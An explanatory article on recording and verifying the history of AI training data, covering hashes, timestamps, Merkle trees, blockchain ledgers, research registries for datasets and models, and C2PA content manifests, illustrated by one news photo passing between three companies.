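# Blockchain-based provenance for AI-generated content: recording and verifying what happens to data before it reaches a generative model

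## What provenance records are and how they are built

Data provenance is the recorded history of a piece of data: where it came from, which operations changed it and who carried them out. It matters for generative models, which learn from huge collections of examples to write text or make pictures, because several companies have usually handled the data before a model trains on it. *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines* (Balan, Learney and Wood, 2025) uses the term for a detailed record of the data's origin and of every transformation before training. Blockchain-based provenance keeps that record, or fingerprints of it, on a ledger shared by many computers, so that no single company can rewrite it unnoticed.

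Most training data has hardly any such record. In *Data Authenticity, Consent, & Provenance for AI are all broken*, Longpre, Mahari and colleagues (2024) found that developers routinely bundle data without tracking or vetting its sources. The problem is worst in collections built from hundreds of other datasets, where the original history is often lost. LAION-5B, a widely used set of captioned images, was removed from the hosting site Hugging Face after people reported thousands of child sexual abuse images in it. Longpre and colleagues concluded that there was only a patchwork of partial systems for data provenance.

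### One picture and three companies

For example, a photo agency supplies a picture with its digital signature and describes it as a photograph of a street protest. A data company licenses the picture, crops it, shrinks it and labels it "protest". A model developer receives it along with about a million others, filters out duplicates and blurred shots, and merges the rest into a training set. Each of these operations is a transformation. A provenance graph is a diagram of these steps, with an arrow from each file to anything made from it. The graph has no cycles because no file can be its own ancestor.

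The three companies do business together without fully trusting one another. The agency suspects that the developer uses more pictures than it pays for. The developer wants assurance that the data company licensed the picture and did not scrape it from a website. The data company doesn't want to be blamed for a label that somebody changed later. Two years later, an outsider, such as a regulator or a person in the picture, asks what happened to it. Each company can produce its own database, but it could have edited the records first.

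The agency's signature covers an exact sequence of bytes. As Balan and colleagues point out, any crop, resize or filter produces a file that the original signature no longer matches. The outsider holds the small cropped version, so the signature alone is not enough. Tracing that version back to the agency's original requires a trustworthy record of each step in between.

Integrity, provenance and authenticity are easy to confuse. Integrity means that the data has not changed since a given moment. Provenance is the data's history. Authenticity means that the content is what it claims to be, in this case a true picture of a real protest. If the photographer had paid twenty friends to wave placards, the agency's signature could still be valid, the file intact, and the records of the crop and the label correct. Integrity and provenance would both hold, but the picture would not be authentic.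 The staging happened before anyone made the first record of the picture, and the later records cover only what happened after that.

### Hashes, signatures and commitments

Almost every provenance system starts from the hash, a short fixed-length fingerprint of a file. SHA-256, a common hash function, turns any input, from one word to a feature film, into 32 bytes. A good hash function is easy to compute, and nobody can feasibly find two different inputs with the same output. If the agency publishes the hash of its picture today and shows the picture next year, anyone can recompute the hash and see that the file is the same. But changing one pixel gives an unrelated hash, so a hash can't show that two pictures are nearly alike.

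A digital signature links a file to its signer. The agency keeps a private key secret and publishes a matching public key. It uses the private key to compute a signature from the file's hash, and anyone can check that signature with the public key. Under the usual standard of security, an attacker who has collected many genuine signatures, even on messages of the attacker's own choosing, still cannot produce a valid signature on a new message. A public key is only a long number, so the outsider learns whose it is from a certificate. This is a statement that the key belongs to a particular company, signed by an organisation that checks identities. The outsider therefore depends on that organisation to check carefully and on the agency to keep its private key safe.

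The data company might want to show later that it chose the label "protest" before any dispute arose, while hiding its labels from competitors in the meantime. Publishing a hash of the label alone would not hide it if there are only a few hundred possible labels, because a competitor could hash them all and look for the match. The company can instead publish a commitment, which is a hash of the label together with a long random number, and reveal both inputs later. Balan and colleagues say a commitment must reveal nothing about the hidden data (hiding) and must be impossible to open to a different value (binding).

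### Proving when a record existed

None of these tools can prove a file's date, because a signer can write any date into the file before signing it. The date matters when a key is stolen. If a thief copies the agency's private key in March, anyone who checks a signature afterwards can't tell whether the agency or the thief made it. Bayer, Haber and Stornetta showed in *Improving the Efficiency and Reliability of Digital Time-Stamping* (1992) that timestamping the document and its signature together solves this problem. If the timestamp is from before the theft, only the agency could have made the signature.

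The simplest kind of trusted timestamp comes from an authority that receives a hash, adds the time and signs the two together. *Time-Stamp Protocol (TSP)* (Adams, 2001) standardised this exchange. The timestamp is evidence only that the data existed before the stated time, so a photographer may have taken a stamped picture years earlier. To show that data was created *after* a given moment, its maker has to include something that nobody could have predicted before then, as kidnappers do when they photograph a hostage holding the day's newspaper.

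A timestamp also doesn't show that the contents are true. Peter Todd, a Bitcoin developer, gives the example of a colleague who denies having said something in an online chat. A timestamped log of the chat wouldn't prove that the colleague said it, because someone who expected the dispute could have timestamped two contradictory logs and shown only the convenient one. Both logs would be correctly dated and unaltered since then.

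That leaves the authority itself, which could lie about the time. Haber and Stornetta (1991), in *How to Time-Stamp a Digital Document*, set out to make such a lie infeasible even for a service in league with its customer. In their main scheme the service numbers its requests and issues for the *n*th request the signed certificate

$$C_n = (n,\ t_n,\ ID_n,\ y_n;\ L_n), \qquad L_n = (t_{n-1},\ ID_{n-1},\ y_{n-1},\ H(L_{n-1}))$$

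where $t_n$ is the time, $ID_n$ the customer, $y_n$ the hash of the customer's document and $H$ a hash function. The linking part $L_n$ carries the previous request's details, plus a hash of the link before that, and so on back to the start. The service can't post-date a document, because the certificate would need data from requests that have not yet arrived. It can't back-date one either. The document's hash would have to appear in the certificates that followed, and other customers already hold those.

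The service could still commit one kind of fraud, by inventing a chain of false certificates longer than even the most suspicious challenger would check. Haber and Stornetta's alternative scheme needs no central service. The document's hash selects *k* witnesses from a public directory, effectively at random, and each witness signs the time. If a fraction ε of the people in the directory are dishonest, a forger must try about $ε^{-k}$ documents before finding one whose witnesses are all dishonest. If half are dishonest and there are 50 witnesses, that is roughly 10<sup>15</sup> attempts.

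Retouched pictures were in the news in 1990, and Haber and Stornetta had photographs in mind from the start. They argued that routine time-stamping would help, since would-be forgers seldom know on the day a picture is taken how they will later want it to look. This argument does not apply to the staged protest, because its forger knew beforehand how the picture should look.

### Merkle trees

Following a chain one link at a time is slow, so Bayer and colleagues replaced the chain with a tree of hashes, a structure that the cryptographer Ralph Merkle had used earlier for directories of public keys. With four files, the tree starts from their hashes, $h_1$ to $h_4$. Hashing $h_1$ and $h_2$ together gives $h_{12}$, and hashing $h_3$ and $h_4$ together gives $h_{34}$. Hashing those two results together gives the root. To show that file 3 is in the tree, its owner supplies $h_4$ and $h_{12}$.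 The checker hashes file 3, hashes the result with $h_4$ to get $h_{34}$, hashes $h_{12}$ with that, and compares the outcome with the published root.

Each doubling of the set adds just one hash to the proof. Suppose that the developer's training set holds 2<sup>20</sup> files, or 1,048,576. The tree has 20 levels above the files' own hashes, and a proof needs one neighbouring hash at each level:

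$$20 \times 32 \text{ bytes} = 640 \text{ bytes}$$

plus 20 bits to record whether each neighbour goes on the left or the right. A full list of the hashes would take about 33.5 megabytes. So the developer can publish a 32-byte root on the day it finalises the set, and years later prove to the agency that the cropped picture was in it, without handing over any other file. Proving that a picture is *absent* is harder, and a plain tree of this kind offers no comparably short way to do it.

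The scheme then works only if the root is public and hard to change. Bayer and colleagues suggested publishing it in newspaper advertisements, since many libraries keep newspapers on microfilm. A mailing-list message, May (1994), quotes the project's plans to close a tree more than once a minute and open a service by the end of that summer. Surety, the company that grew out of the work, describes on its page *Our Technology* a weekly summary hash printed in *The New York Times*. One of the inventors explained in NYSSCPA's *Inventors of Blockchain Explain Project's Humble Beginnings, Sound Warnings About Its Future* that every bit of the printed number depends on every request since the service began in 1995.

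### How a blockchain reaches agreement

In 2008, the paper *Bitcoin*, by the pseudonymous Satoshi Nakamoto, replaced the newspaper with a network of computers. Three of the paper's eight references are to work by Haber and Stornetta. The cryptographer Jean-Jacques Quisquater thinks the timestamping schemes of the early 1990s were already blockchains, except that they lacked mining and a way to resolve forks.

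A blockchain is a ledger whose entries are grouped into blocks, each containing a hash of the one before. *Blockchain Technology Overview* (Yaga, Mell and colleagues, 2018), a primer from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, describes it as tamper evident, because altering an old block breaks every later link, and tamper resistant, because the computers in the network all keep copies and follow common rules for settling conflicts. The hard part is deciding who adds the next block when nobody is in charge.

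Bitcoin uses proof of work. Computers gather new entries into a candidate block and try different numbers in it until the block's hash begins with enough zeros. This takes an enormous number of attempts, but other computers can check the result with a single hash. The first computer to succeed broadcasts its block, and the others accept it by building on it. If two blocks appear at once, the chain forks, and the computers settle on whichever branch grows longer. To rewrite an old entry, an attacker must redo the work for that block and all later ones, and then overtake the honest computers. If the attacker finds a share *q* of new blocks and the honest computers find a larger share *p*, the attacker's chance of ever catching up from *z* blocks behind is $(q/p)^z$.

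Nakamoto also accounted for work that the attacker does in secret while the victim waits. An attacker with 10% of the computing power has less than a 0.1% chance of replacing a block once 5 more blocks have followed it. Keeping the chance that low takes 24 blocks if the attacker has 30% of the power, and 340 blocks, or more than two days at ten minutes a block, if the attacker has 45%. No wait is long enough if the attacker has a majority.

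Bitcoin is a public blockchain, which anyone may read, write to or help run. A permissioned blockchain restricts these roles to named members, who can agree by exchanging signed votes, without Bitcoin's heavy use of electricity. Research on getting mutually distrusting machines to agree on one sequence of commands is older than Bitcoin, and a survey by NIST covers methods for both public and permissioned blockchains. The standard voting protocols for unreliable networks need at least 3*f* + 1 members to withstand *f* dishonest ones. A ledger run by just the agency, the data company and the developer could not withstand even one dishonest member, so they would need a fourth, perhaps a trade body or an auditor.

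On either kind of ledger, designers normally store only hashes and keep the pictures elsewhere. Every full member keeps a copy of everything on the ledger, so each byte is paid for many times. Todd once priced storage on Bitcoin SV, a low-fee offshoot of Bitcoin, at $644 per gigabyte, compared with 1.2 cents per gigabyte a year in Amazon's archive service. Over 25 years, that made the blockchain about 2,000 times more expensive. At those prices, which are now old, storing a terabyte of training pictures on the blockchain would have cost $644,000. A single Merkle root covers the same terabyte in 32 bytes. Storing only hashes also protects confidentiality, since the agency sells its pictures and does not want to post them on a permanent ledger that anyone can read.

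OpenTimestamps, which Todd opened to the public in 2016, combines these parts in a free service. The user's program hashes a file, mixes in random bytes and sends the result to a server, which gathers everything it receives within one second into a Merkle tree. A few hours later, a single Bitcoin transaction commits to the roots of many such trees. The user gets a small proof file that lists the hashing steps from the original file to a Bitcoin block. Anyone with a copy of the blockchain can replay those steps. The servers may fail or refuse a request, but they cannot forge a date. Todd expects Bitcoin's clock to be right to within two or three hours, and almost certainly within a day, which is accurate enough for a picture that takes months to reach a training set.

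Timestamping can handle large collections with little difficulty. Digital Journal's *Internet Archive ‘carbon dated’ using Bitcoin technology* reported that the project had stamped about 750 million of the archive's files, which by Todd's account took one Bitcoin transaction. In a single tree of that size, each proof would need 30 hashes, or 960 bytes. A talk at the software conference SFSCON (2025) reported that dozens of companies use the service. Old stamps may also become more useful as generators improve, since a file with a valid stamp from 2016 cannot have come from a model built ten years later. The forum post *timestamping through the Singularity* proposes stamping existing scientific papers and books in bulk, largely for this reason.

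### Five positions

People who want to document the picture's journey use the same few tools but disagree about how to combine them. Some would have all three companies record every step on a shared blockchain, where smart contracts (programs stored on the chain) apply fixed rules to each entry. Supporters of C2PA, an open industry standard, would rather attach a signed record of origin and edits to the file itself, so that the record travels with the picture. Others would rely on hardware, with a protected area of a processor signing a statement of which program it ran on the picture and an append-only public log listing these statements. Some cryptographers want the data company to supply a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that the small picture is a correct crop of a signed original without revealing the original. Sceptics reply that even if all four methods work perfectly, they don't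 prove that the protest happened.

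## The case for recording every step on a shared blockchain

Supporters of a shared blockchain argue that no single party should control the history. If the agency keeps the only database of what happened to its picture, the data company and the developer have to trust the agency. Moving the database to one of them only changes who has to trust whom. One of the companies could buy or pressure a neutral registrar, which could also go out of business before anybody asks about the picture. Lüthi, Gagnaux and Gygli (2020), in *Distributed Ledger for Provenance Tracking of Artificial Intelligence Assets*, argue that dependence on a single authority discourages companies from working together and sharing good data. A shared ledger removes that dependence, since each company writes its own entries and the others hold copies.

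This argument suits AI well. *Towards Enabling Trusted Artificial Intelligence via Blockchain* (Sarpatwar, Vaculin and colleagues, 2019) points out that often one organisation curates the data, another trains the model, and someone else uses it. The user needs to know what went into the model, and no single company's internal records cover every step.

A ledger also lets the companies enforce shared rules. A smart contract can withhold approval for training on a picture if its licence has lapsed, or update several linked entries together so that either all of them change or none do. An ordinary database can do this too, but whoever administers it can switch the rules off.

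### From file logs to trade between companies

Early systems were less ambitious. ProvChain, which Xueping Liang, Sachin Shetty and colleagues presented in 2017, recorded what people did to files in a cloud storage service. Old Dominion University's *Data Provenance Assurance using Blockchain* describes how it worked. Hooks in the storage software caught each operation on a file as it happened. The system hashed the record of the operation, put the hash into a blockchain transaction and kept a receipt identifying the transaction and its block. It also hashed the user's identifier so that the people running the blockchain's computers couldn't tell whose file it was. An auditor could use the receipt to fetch the transaction and check the record against it.

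ProvChain made it hard for the storage company to rewrite its log, but it left all the checking to one auditor outside the blockchain. *Security Services Using Blockchains* (2018) objected that ProvChain therefore made no use of the way a blockchain's members reach agreement. *Using Blockchain and smart contracts for secure data provenance management* (2017) notes that DataProv, another 2017 system, validated changes before logging them, whereas ProvChain verified them afterward. In SmartProvenance, the version of DataProv that its designers published in 2018, the people involved voted to approve or reject each proposed change.

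These systems followed single files. *Blockchain Enabled AI Marketplace* (Sarpatwar, Ganapavarapu and colleagues, 2019), from IBM Research, applied the idea to companies that trade data. Its example is a new cancer hospital that wants to train a model but has only a small sample of data from its own patients. The hospital needs matching data from cancer centres elsewhere, which don't want to reveal their records. In each round, every centre calculates how much its best remaining data point would improve the match and submits that figure as a bid. A coordinator picks the highest bid, receives the data point in scrambled form and checks that the centre bid honestly.

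The order of the bids affects who gets paid what, because a data point is worth less to a buyer who already has similar ones. A company that could reorder the record afterwards could raise its own share. The group built three versions to measure how much time preventing this would add. Compared with the version that had no ledger, the one with a ledger and a trusted coordinator took roughly twice as long, and the one in which nobody had to trust anybody took roughly five times as long. Participants could do without trust in the sense that an independent auditor could detect cheating once the process was over. A fivefold slowdown matters in an auction with many rounds, but it would hardly matter for the agency's picture, which goes through a handful of steps over several months.

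### A family tree for data

Lüthi and colleagues set out to generalise IBM's scheme, in which every operation had to end in a trained model, so it could not record a crop, which only turns one picture into another. Their provenance graph has three kinds of node: datasets (any collection of digital data), operations (any program) and models (the output of training). An operation can turn one dataset into another, reduce several datasets to one, or produce a model.

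They wrote the graph as a smart contract for Ethereum, a public blockchain. To register something, a company calls the contract's `addAsset` function and supplies the file's hash as an identifier, a web address for the file, a short description and the identifiers of its parents. The contract automatically makes the caller the entry's maintainer. The running example would produce these entries:

| Entry | Who registers it | Kind | Parents |
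|---|---|---|---|
| A: original picture | Agency | Dataset | None |
| B: crop-and-resize program | Data company | Operation | None |
| C: small picture | Data company | Dataset | A, B |
| D: labelling tool | Data company | Operation | None |
| E: small picture labelled "protest" | Data company | Dataset | C, D |
| F: filter-and-merge program | Developer | Operation | None |
| G: training set | Developer | Dataset | E, F and about a million other pictures |
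| H: training program | Developer | Operation | None |
| I: trained model | Developer | Model | G, H |

When the data company registers C, the contract writes two events to the blockchain, `ParentOf(C, A)` and `ParentOf(C, B)`, together with the reverse links `ChildOf(A, C)` and `ChildOf(B, C)`. An outsider who holds the small picture can hash it, find entry C and read its `ParentOf` events to reach A and B. Repeating the search from each parent leads to entries that have no parents. The agency can follow the `ChildOf` links to see which training sets and models came from its picture.

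The files stay off the blockchain. The agency encrypts its picture with a secret key before putting it online. To get the picture, the data company creates a new pair of keys and calls `requestAccess` with the public one. The agency's software encrypts the secret key with that public key and publishes the result through `grantAccess`. Only the data company can decrypt the result. The agency also gets a permanent list of everyone it has given access, so it knows whom to contact if a person in the picture asks for its removal. Lüthi and colleagues acknowledge that a recipient can still pass the key to someone else.

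`addAsset` doesn't check whether the parents a caller lists are the true ones. If the data company scraped the picture from a website, it can register the picture with no parent, or list a properly licensed picture as the parent instead. The agency might spot the false entry, but only if it knows to look. The contract also doesn't check who made a file, so anyone who registers the agency's picture before the agency does becomes its maintainer. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a survey, notes more generally that a blockchain record of provenance doesn't prove what a training set contained.

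### The surgical-video case

Lüthi and colleagues tried out the contract on a project at the Technical University of Munich that develops AI to support surgery. Cameras and sensors record operations, and staff filter and anonymise the recordings. A program prepares the data, experts label it, and another program splits it into parts for training, validation and testing. An outside data scientist receives the training and validation parts and later sends back a model. Describing this process took 11 registrations and three messages about access.

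Ethereum measures the work in each transaction in units called gas. The sender pays for gas in ether, the blockchain's currency, so the cost in dollars is the gas used times the gas price times the price of ether. The reported figures range from 74,669 to 156,525 gas, but the higher ones cover two registrations. A single registration took 75,000 to 80,000 gas. The paper gives the cost of the whole project as less than $3, and the listed items add up to $2.21.

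Those costs don't follow from the prices that the paper states, which are a billionth of an ether (1 gwei) per unit of gas and $210 per ether. The cheapest registration should have cost

$$74{,}669 \times 10^{-9} \times 210 = 0.0157 \text{ dollars}$$

or 1.57 cents, and the paper prints 15.7. The other costs that appear beside a gas figure are too high by the same factor of ten. Either the gas price was really 10 gwei, or the whole project would have cost about 22 cents.

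Size is a more serious problem than price. At the time, Ethereum's limit of about 7 million gas allowed an asset at most about 1,200 parents, and the developer's training set has about a million. The developer would have to register 834 intermediate collections and then merge them into one. Alternatively, the data company could cheaply register its whole delivery as a single compressed file, which the protocol allows. But the graph would then stop at the delivery, and tracing one picture through it would require a further record, such as a Merkle tree of the contents.

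Lüthi and colleagues tested the contract only on a local network, so they didn't measure how long the companies would wait for Ethereum to confirm each entry.

### Licences and retraining

The graph shows where a picture came from but not whether anyone had permission to use it. *Is Your AI Truly Yours?* (Sai, Wang and colleagues, 2024) describes IBis, a system that adds licences and has linked registries for datasets, licences and models. Before training, the developer registers the agency's pictures and looks for a licence that covers them. A smart contract checks the licence's conditions, such as the expiry date or the countries where the developer may operate. If there is no valid licence, the system emails the agency, which can draft one in its usual contract software. The licence goes onto the ledger once both companies have signed it. After training, the developer registers the model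 with a list of the datasets used to train it.

When the developer retrains the model on new pictures, IBis links the entries for the old and new models to each other. Before retraining, the developer can check every licence behind the old model, since some may have expired. A renewal adds a new licence and leaves the old one in place, so the companies can still show which terms applied in an earlier year. DECORAIT and Content ARCs, two related designs, focus on letting creators state their consent and licence terms for individual works.

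IBis runs on Canton, which, unlike most permissioned ledgers, sends each company's computer only the entries that the company is entitled to see. A rival agency therefore can't learn what the developer agreed to pay. Hyperledger Fabric, the permissioned blockchain that the IBM group used, instead gives every member of a channel a copy of the channel's entire ledger.

This confidentiality removes part of the benefit of a shared record. Both companies sign the licence, but the developer alone creates the entries for datasets and models, and in the prototype only the developer can read them. The agency can't look up which models used its picture and has to wait for a notification, which the system may send if the licence calls for one. If the agency suspects the developer of using more pictures than it pays for, IBis doesn't give the agency much help.

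Sai and colleagues tested the prototype with three nodes on one rented machine. Finding the datasets behind a model took about 1.5 seconds, and finding their licences took about 3. The number of companies made no noticeable difference, but the time grew in proportion to the number of datasets per model, which the tests took up to 100. IBis assumes that each dataset has one copyright owner and that the developer knows who it is. This works for pictures from a few dozen agencies, but a developer that scraped a million pictures from 100,000 owners would first have to identify them all, and would then need a thousand times as many datasets as the largest test used.

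### Prompts and generated pictures

Data also reaches a generative model through prompts. *Towards trustworthy management of AIGC copyright* (Jiang, Su and colleagues, 2026) describes a system called AIGC-Chain that records this stage, mainly to help settle who owns the result. The paper cites a 2023 case in which the Beijing Internet Court recognised a plaintiff's copyright in an AI-generated image. The plaintiff had submitted a full record of the prompts and settings.

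Suppose an advertiser asks the developer's model for a picture. The advertiser signs the prompt and the developer countersigns it. The advertiser then posts a hash of the prompt to the ledger, so the wording stays secret. Once the model has made the picture, both parties sign it too. The developer posts a signature covering the number of generation steps, the random seed and the date, and the advertiser posts the picture's hash. For diffusion models, which produce a picture by removing noise in stages, the design also requires recording the noise settings and the intermediate images.

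Courts and copyright offices take part as auditors and keep full copies of the ledger. In a dispute, the advertiser and the developer each give the auditor their transaction numbers, along with the prompt and the logs. The auditor checks these against the ledger and then decides ownership manually.

To find out quickly whether a transaction belongs to a particular picture, the auditor uses a Bloom filter, a short array of bits stored with the picture's entry. Each genuine transaction marks a few positions in the array, which hash functions select. A later check looks at whether those positions carry the right marks. The filter never rejects a genuine transaction, but it occasionally accepts a false one. With *k* hash functions, *m* positions and *n* transactions, the chance of this is about

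$$\left(1 - e^{-kn/m}\right)^k$$

AIGC-Chain uses a Bloom filter with 10 hash functions and 288 positions for at most 20 transactions, which gives a false-positive rate of about 0.1%. The auditor therefore treats a match as a first screening and still has to read the transaction.

Jiang and colleagues ran AIGC-Chain on a test network with eight validators, the computers that approve new blocks. The advertiser's request used the most gas of any transaction, up to 217,370. The design makes it hard for either the advertiser or the developer to change their account alone. But if the two agree on a false prompt before they sign anything, the record will still look consistent to the auditor.

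### Giving companies a reason to report

All these systems depend on companies to write entries, and a company may gain little by announcing that it used somebody else's data. *Attestream* (Oda, 2026) proposes cutting off customers that don't report. The system is for data that arrives in regular batches, such as daily sensor readings. The provider and the customer both sign each delivery, so neither can deny it later. The customer then has a set time, perhaps a day, to register a model it trained on the batch. If it misses the deadline, the smart contract won't register the next delivery, and the supply stops until the provider restores it.

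A customer can get around this by registering the hash of a junk file. According to Oda, the smart contract would accept it for about 177,000 gas, the same as an honest report. But the false hash stays on the ledger under the customer's signature, and the provider's legal contract could include a right to inspect the model behind it. That makes lying riskier, although someone still has to inspect the model.

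Each customer also receives a slightly different copy of the data, so the provider can tell who leaked it. In Oda's tests with 50 customers, the hidden mark in a picture survived heavy compression every time. However, the data company's first step is cropping, which Oda lists among the operations that can defeat the mark.

Santos (2026), in *EVM-Anchored Provenance for AI-Assisted Code Evolution*, applies a similar method to programming with AI assistants, where the prompts and edits could later serve as training data. Each version of the code gets a numbered entry with a hash and the location of the full record. Santos notes that these entries establish when a record existed, where it came in the sequence and which key submitted it, but like any timestamp, they don't establish that the record was true. For users who only need a timestamp, Santos recommends OpenTimestamps or a free public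 log.

### What the entries cost now

The dollar figures in these papers go out of date quickly. EconoTimes' *Ether’s $1,400 Snapshot Shows a Wide Gap From Its All-Time High* (2026) put ether at about $1,400 in early December, nearly seven times the price that Lüthi and colleagues used. Earlier in the year it had been well above $3,000, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Ethereum drops 6.1% to $1,328, a new low for 2026* (2026). Gas prices also change, so the table below assumes ether at $1,400 and shows three of them: the 1 gwei that Lüthi and colleagues stated, and Oda's assumptions of 5 gwei for Ethereum and 0.05 gwei for a rollup. A rollup is a cheaper blockchain that processes transactions itself and posts its data to Ethereum. It charges an extra fee for posting, which the table omits.

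| Record | Gas | Ethereum at 1 gwei | Ethereum at 5 gwei | Rollup at 0.05 gwei |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One registration (Lüthi and colleagues) | 74,669 | $0.10 | $0.52 | $0.005 |
| Whole surgical project (Lüthi and colleagues) | about 1,050,000 | $1.47 | $7.35 | $0.07 |
| One version of a program (Santos) | 103,282 | $0.14 | $0.72 | $0.007 |
| Request for a generated picture (Jiang and colleagues) | 217,370 | $0.30 | $1.52 | $0.02 |
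| One delivery, from preparation to resale of the model (Oda) | 657,086 | $0.92 | $4.60 | $0.05 |

These amounts are easy to justify for a single valuable picture or a daily delivery of commercial data. But registering a million pictures separately on Ethereum at 1 gwei would cost about $105,000 for each step in their history. Linking them all to the training set would add about $8,000, assuming the roughly 5,800 gas per parent implied by the limit of 1,200.

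A rollup greatly reduces the cost. Santos estimates that 10,000 entries would cost $17.90 to $34.80 with ether at $3,000. At that rate, a million would cost about $1,800 to $3,500, or less than half that at December's ether price. Santos assumes a very low gas price of 0.005 gwei. The gas price for the last entry in Santos's own trial was 200 times as high, but that was on a test network, where prices are a poor guide. Members of a permissioned blockchain can avoid these fees, but they have to run the computers themselves.

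Batching is cheaper still, but it gives up the distinctive benefits of recording every step on the blockchain. If the data company gathers 100 entries into a Merkle tree and posts only the root, Santos expects the cost per entry to fall about 200-fold. The ledger then has no separate entry for each picture, so a smart contract can't react to a picture's licence or block its use. The data company again keeps the detailed graph on its own computers, and the blockchain holds only a fingerprint of it, which makes the system similar to the timestamping services of the 1990s.

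Someone also has to hold ether and submit the transactions. Some registries have an operator do this for their users, which brings back a middleman who could enter the wrong name. *Trustless Provenance Trees* (2026) calls this the operator trust problem.

### Pilots and routine use

News photography has come closest to using this in practice. Starling Lab, a research centre founded by Stanford University and the USC Shoah Foundation, ran a pilot with Reuters and Canon that Reuters described in 2023. A prototype camera signed pictures as a photographer took them in Ukraine. Reuters then registered the pictures on a public blockchain and kept a record of its picture desk's edits. Reuters did what the agency does in the running example, but only as a demonstration, and it did not generally handle its pictures this way.

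Numbers Protocol, a project from Taiwan, has a phone app that signs photographs and registers them on the project's own blockchain. The app is an ongoing service open to anyone, not just a pilot, but a registration doesn't show that anyone later relied on the record. Both projects focus on the route from the camera to publication, which ends before the data company starts cropping.

Registries for training data are at an earlier stage. IBis and AIGC-Chain ran on test networks that their designers controlled, and Oda measured Attestream on a local one. Santos had made all 14 of the entries that his system had on a public test network when the report came out in October 2026. *Infusion of Blockchain to Establish Trustworthiness in AI Supported Software Evolution* (2026), a literature review, found only four studies on training data. Most of the proposals explained how to make the data's history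 auditable but gave few details of its sources, scope or quality controls.

Developers do keep such histories, but they can do it without a blockchain. *SLAI T-Rex* (2026), a report on further training of the DeepSeek-V4 models, describes a five-stage pipeline from training to evaluation. Each stage saves a description next to its output and copies it to a central registry of ordinary JSON files. This is sensible inside one organisation, where nobody needs protection from a rival's edits. The argument for a blockchain applies once data passes between companies with conflicting interests, but no published test of these training-data registries had such companies writing to the same ledger.

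## The case for signed records that travel with the file

Rival companies may not need to write to the same ledger. The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry group, publishes an open standard for a signed record called a manifest, which normally sits inside the picture's file. The public sees manifests under the brand name Content Credentials. Each company that changes the picture adds its own manifest, so anyone who receives the file also receives its history.

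The standard's backers say it doesn't require a blockchain. In July, IPTC (2026), a standards body for the news industry, published answers to publishers' common questions about C2PA. Its answer on whether they need a blockchain begins with "No". The Content Authenticity Initiative, which Adobe founded in 2019 to promote the technology, says on its *Frequently-asked questions* page that manifests can work with a blockchain but don't need one. It gives Starling Lab and Numbers Protocol as examples of projects that combine the two.

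The argument is largely practical. C2PA (2025) was designed to use established standards where possible, so it relies on X.509 certificates, which websites already use for secure connections. C2PA's *FAQs* add that a camera can sign a picture without an internet connection and that a manifest usually takes up only kilobytes. The data company doesn't have to buy ether, run a blockchain node or join a consortium that the agency prefers.

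### From assertions to a signature

A manifest starts with assertions, which are labelled statements about a file, such as when a camera took a picture or what an editor did to it. Every standard manifest must have an assertion that lists actions. The first action is either `c2pa.created`, for a new file, or `c2pa.opened`, for an existing one. For new content, the software must also state the source type, such as a camera or a generative model.

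Another assertion contains the hard binding, a hash that ties the manifest to the exact contents of the file. The hash has to leave out the part of the file that holds the manifest, because otherwise adding the manifest would change the hash. Software used to list the parts that the hash covered, but an attacker could then add material outside those parts and change the picture without changing the hash. C2PA therefore has the software list what to leave out and hash everything else.

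The software then puts a hash of each assertion into a claim and signs the claim. If somebody later edits an assertion, its hash no longer matches, and if they edit the hash as well, the signature check fails. A trusted timestamp shows that the signature existed by a certain time. A camera may be offline when it signs, so a program that handles the file later can add a timestamp in a separate manifest.

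The software records a file's ingredients, which are the files that went into making it, and how each one is related to it. The original of a cropped picture is its `parentOf` ingredient. A montage has several `componentOf` ingredients, and a prompt or starting image for a generative model is an `inputTo` ingredient. The software keeps the earlier manifests in the new file, so a reader can follow the ingredients back through them to reconstruct the provenance graph.

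### The manifests for the protest picture

In simplified form, the running example would produce these manifests:

| Part | Original picture | Small picture | Labelled picture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actions | `c2pa.created`, with a camera as the source | `c2pa.opened`, `c2pa.cropped`, `c2pa.resized` | `c2pa.opened`, then a change to the metadata |
| Ingredient | None | Original picture (`parentOf`) | Small picture (`parentOf`) |
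| Hard binding | Hash of the original | Hash of the small picture | No new hash, as the pixels are the same |
| Other assertions | Description and permission to train | None | The label "protest" |
| Organisation named | Agency | Data company | Data company |
| Signature on the claim | Agency's signing software | Data company's editing software | Data company's labelling software |

Adding the label doesn't alter the picture, so the data company can use a C2PA update manifest, which adds statements and keeps the existing hard binding. The crop and the resize share one manifest because C2PA advises creating one only at significant moments, such as when an editor exports a finished file. Signing takes time and may require contact with an online service.

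Two years later, an outsider with the labelled picture can hash it, compare the result with the hash in the small picture's manifest, check the signatures and read the steps back to the agency. The outsider can't repeat the hash check for the original, because the file contains the original's manifest but not the original. C2PA acknowledges that fully verifying an ingredient requires access to it. Without that access, the manifest shows only that the editing software checked the original when it opened the file. The outsider has to trust that the software cropped the agency's picture and didn't swap in another.

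Manifests also link only backwards, from a file to its sources, so the records of which training sets someone made from the agency's picture sit in copies that the agency may never see. With the Ethereum contract that Lüthi and colleagues designed, the agency could look up those training sets.

### Whom the outsider has to trust

The signature on the claim identifies a product, not the company that used it. *Identity Assertion* (2024), from the Creator Assertions Working Group (CAWG), explains that the vendor of the software or hardware that made the claim issues the signature. CAWG writes extensions to the C2PA standard, and one of these lets the agency add its name in a separate assertion that it signs with a second certificate.

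The product's certificate comes from a certificate authority on the C2PA Trust List. To get one, the vendor submits the product to C2PA's conformance programme, which checks it against the specification and security requirements. The certificate includes an assurance level, which shows how much scrutiny the product passed.

The agency's own certificate belongs to a different system, IPTC's list of verified news publishers. IPTC says a certificate for the list costs from hundreds to low thousands of dollars or euros a year. It checks that an applicant publishes news but doesn't judge whether that news is good or true. The data company publishes no news, so it would need another way to prove its identity.

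The outsider therefore depends on C2PA to list careful certificate authorities, and on those authorities to check whom they certify. The agency and the data company have to make true statements and protect their keys, and the editing software has to record its edits correctly. An attacker who takes over a phone can make it sign a false picture with a genuine key, so C2PA's claim that faking a manifest would require breaking current cryptography is too strong.

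C2PA decides which certificate authorities are trusted, and its steering committee includes Adobe, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Sony, which sell many of the products that sign the records. Supporters of shared blockchains would object that this makes C2PA itself a central authority. But these companies have less influence than one that keeps the only database, because C2PA doesn't hold the picture's history and can't quietly rewrite a manifest that others have already received.

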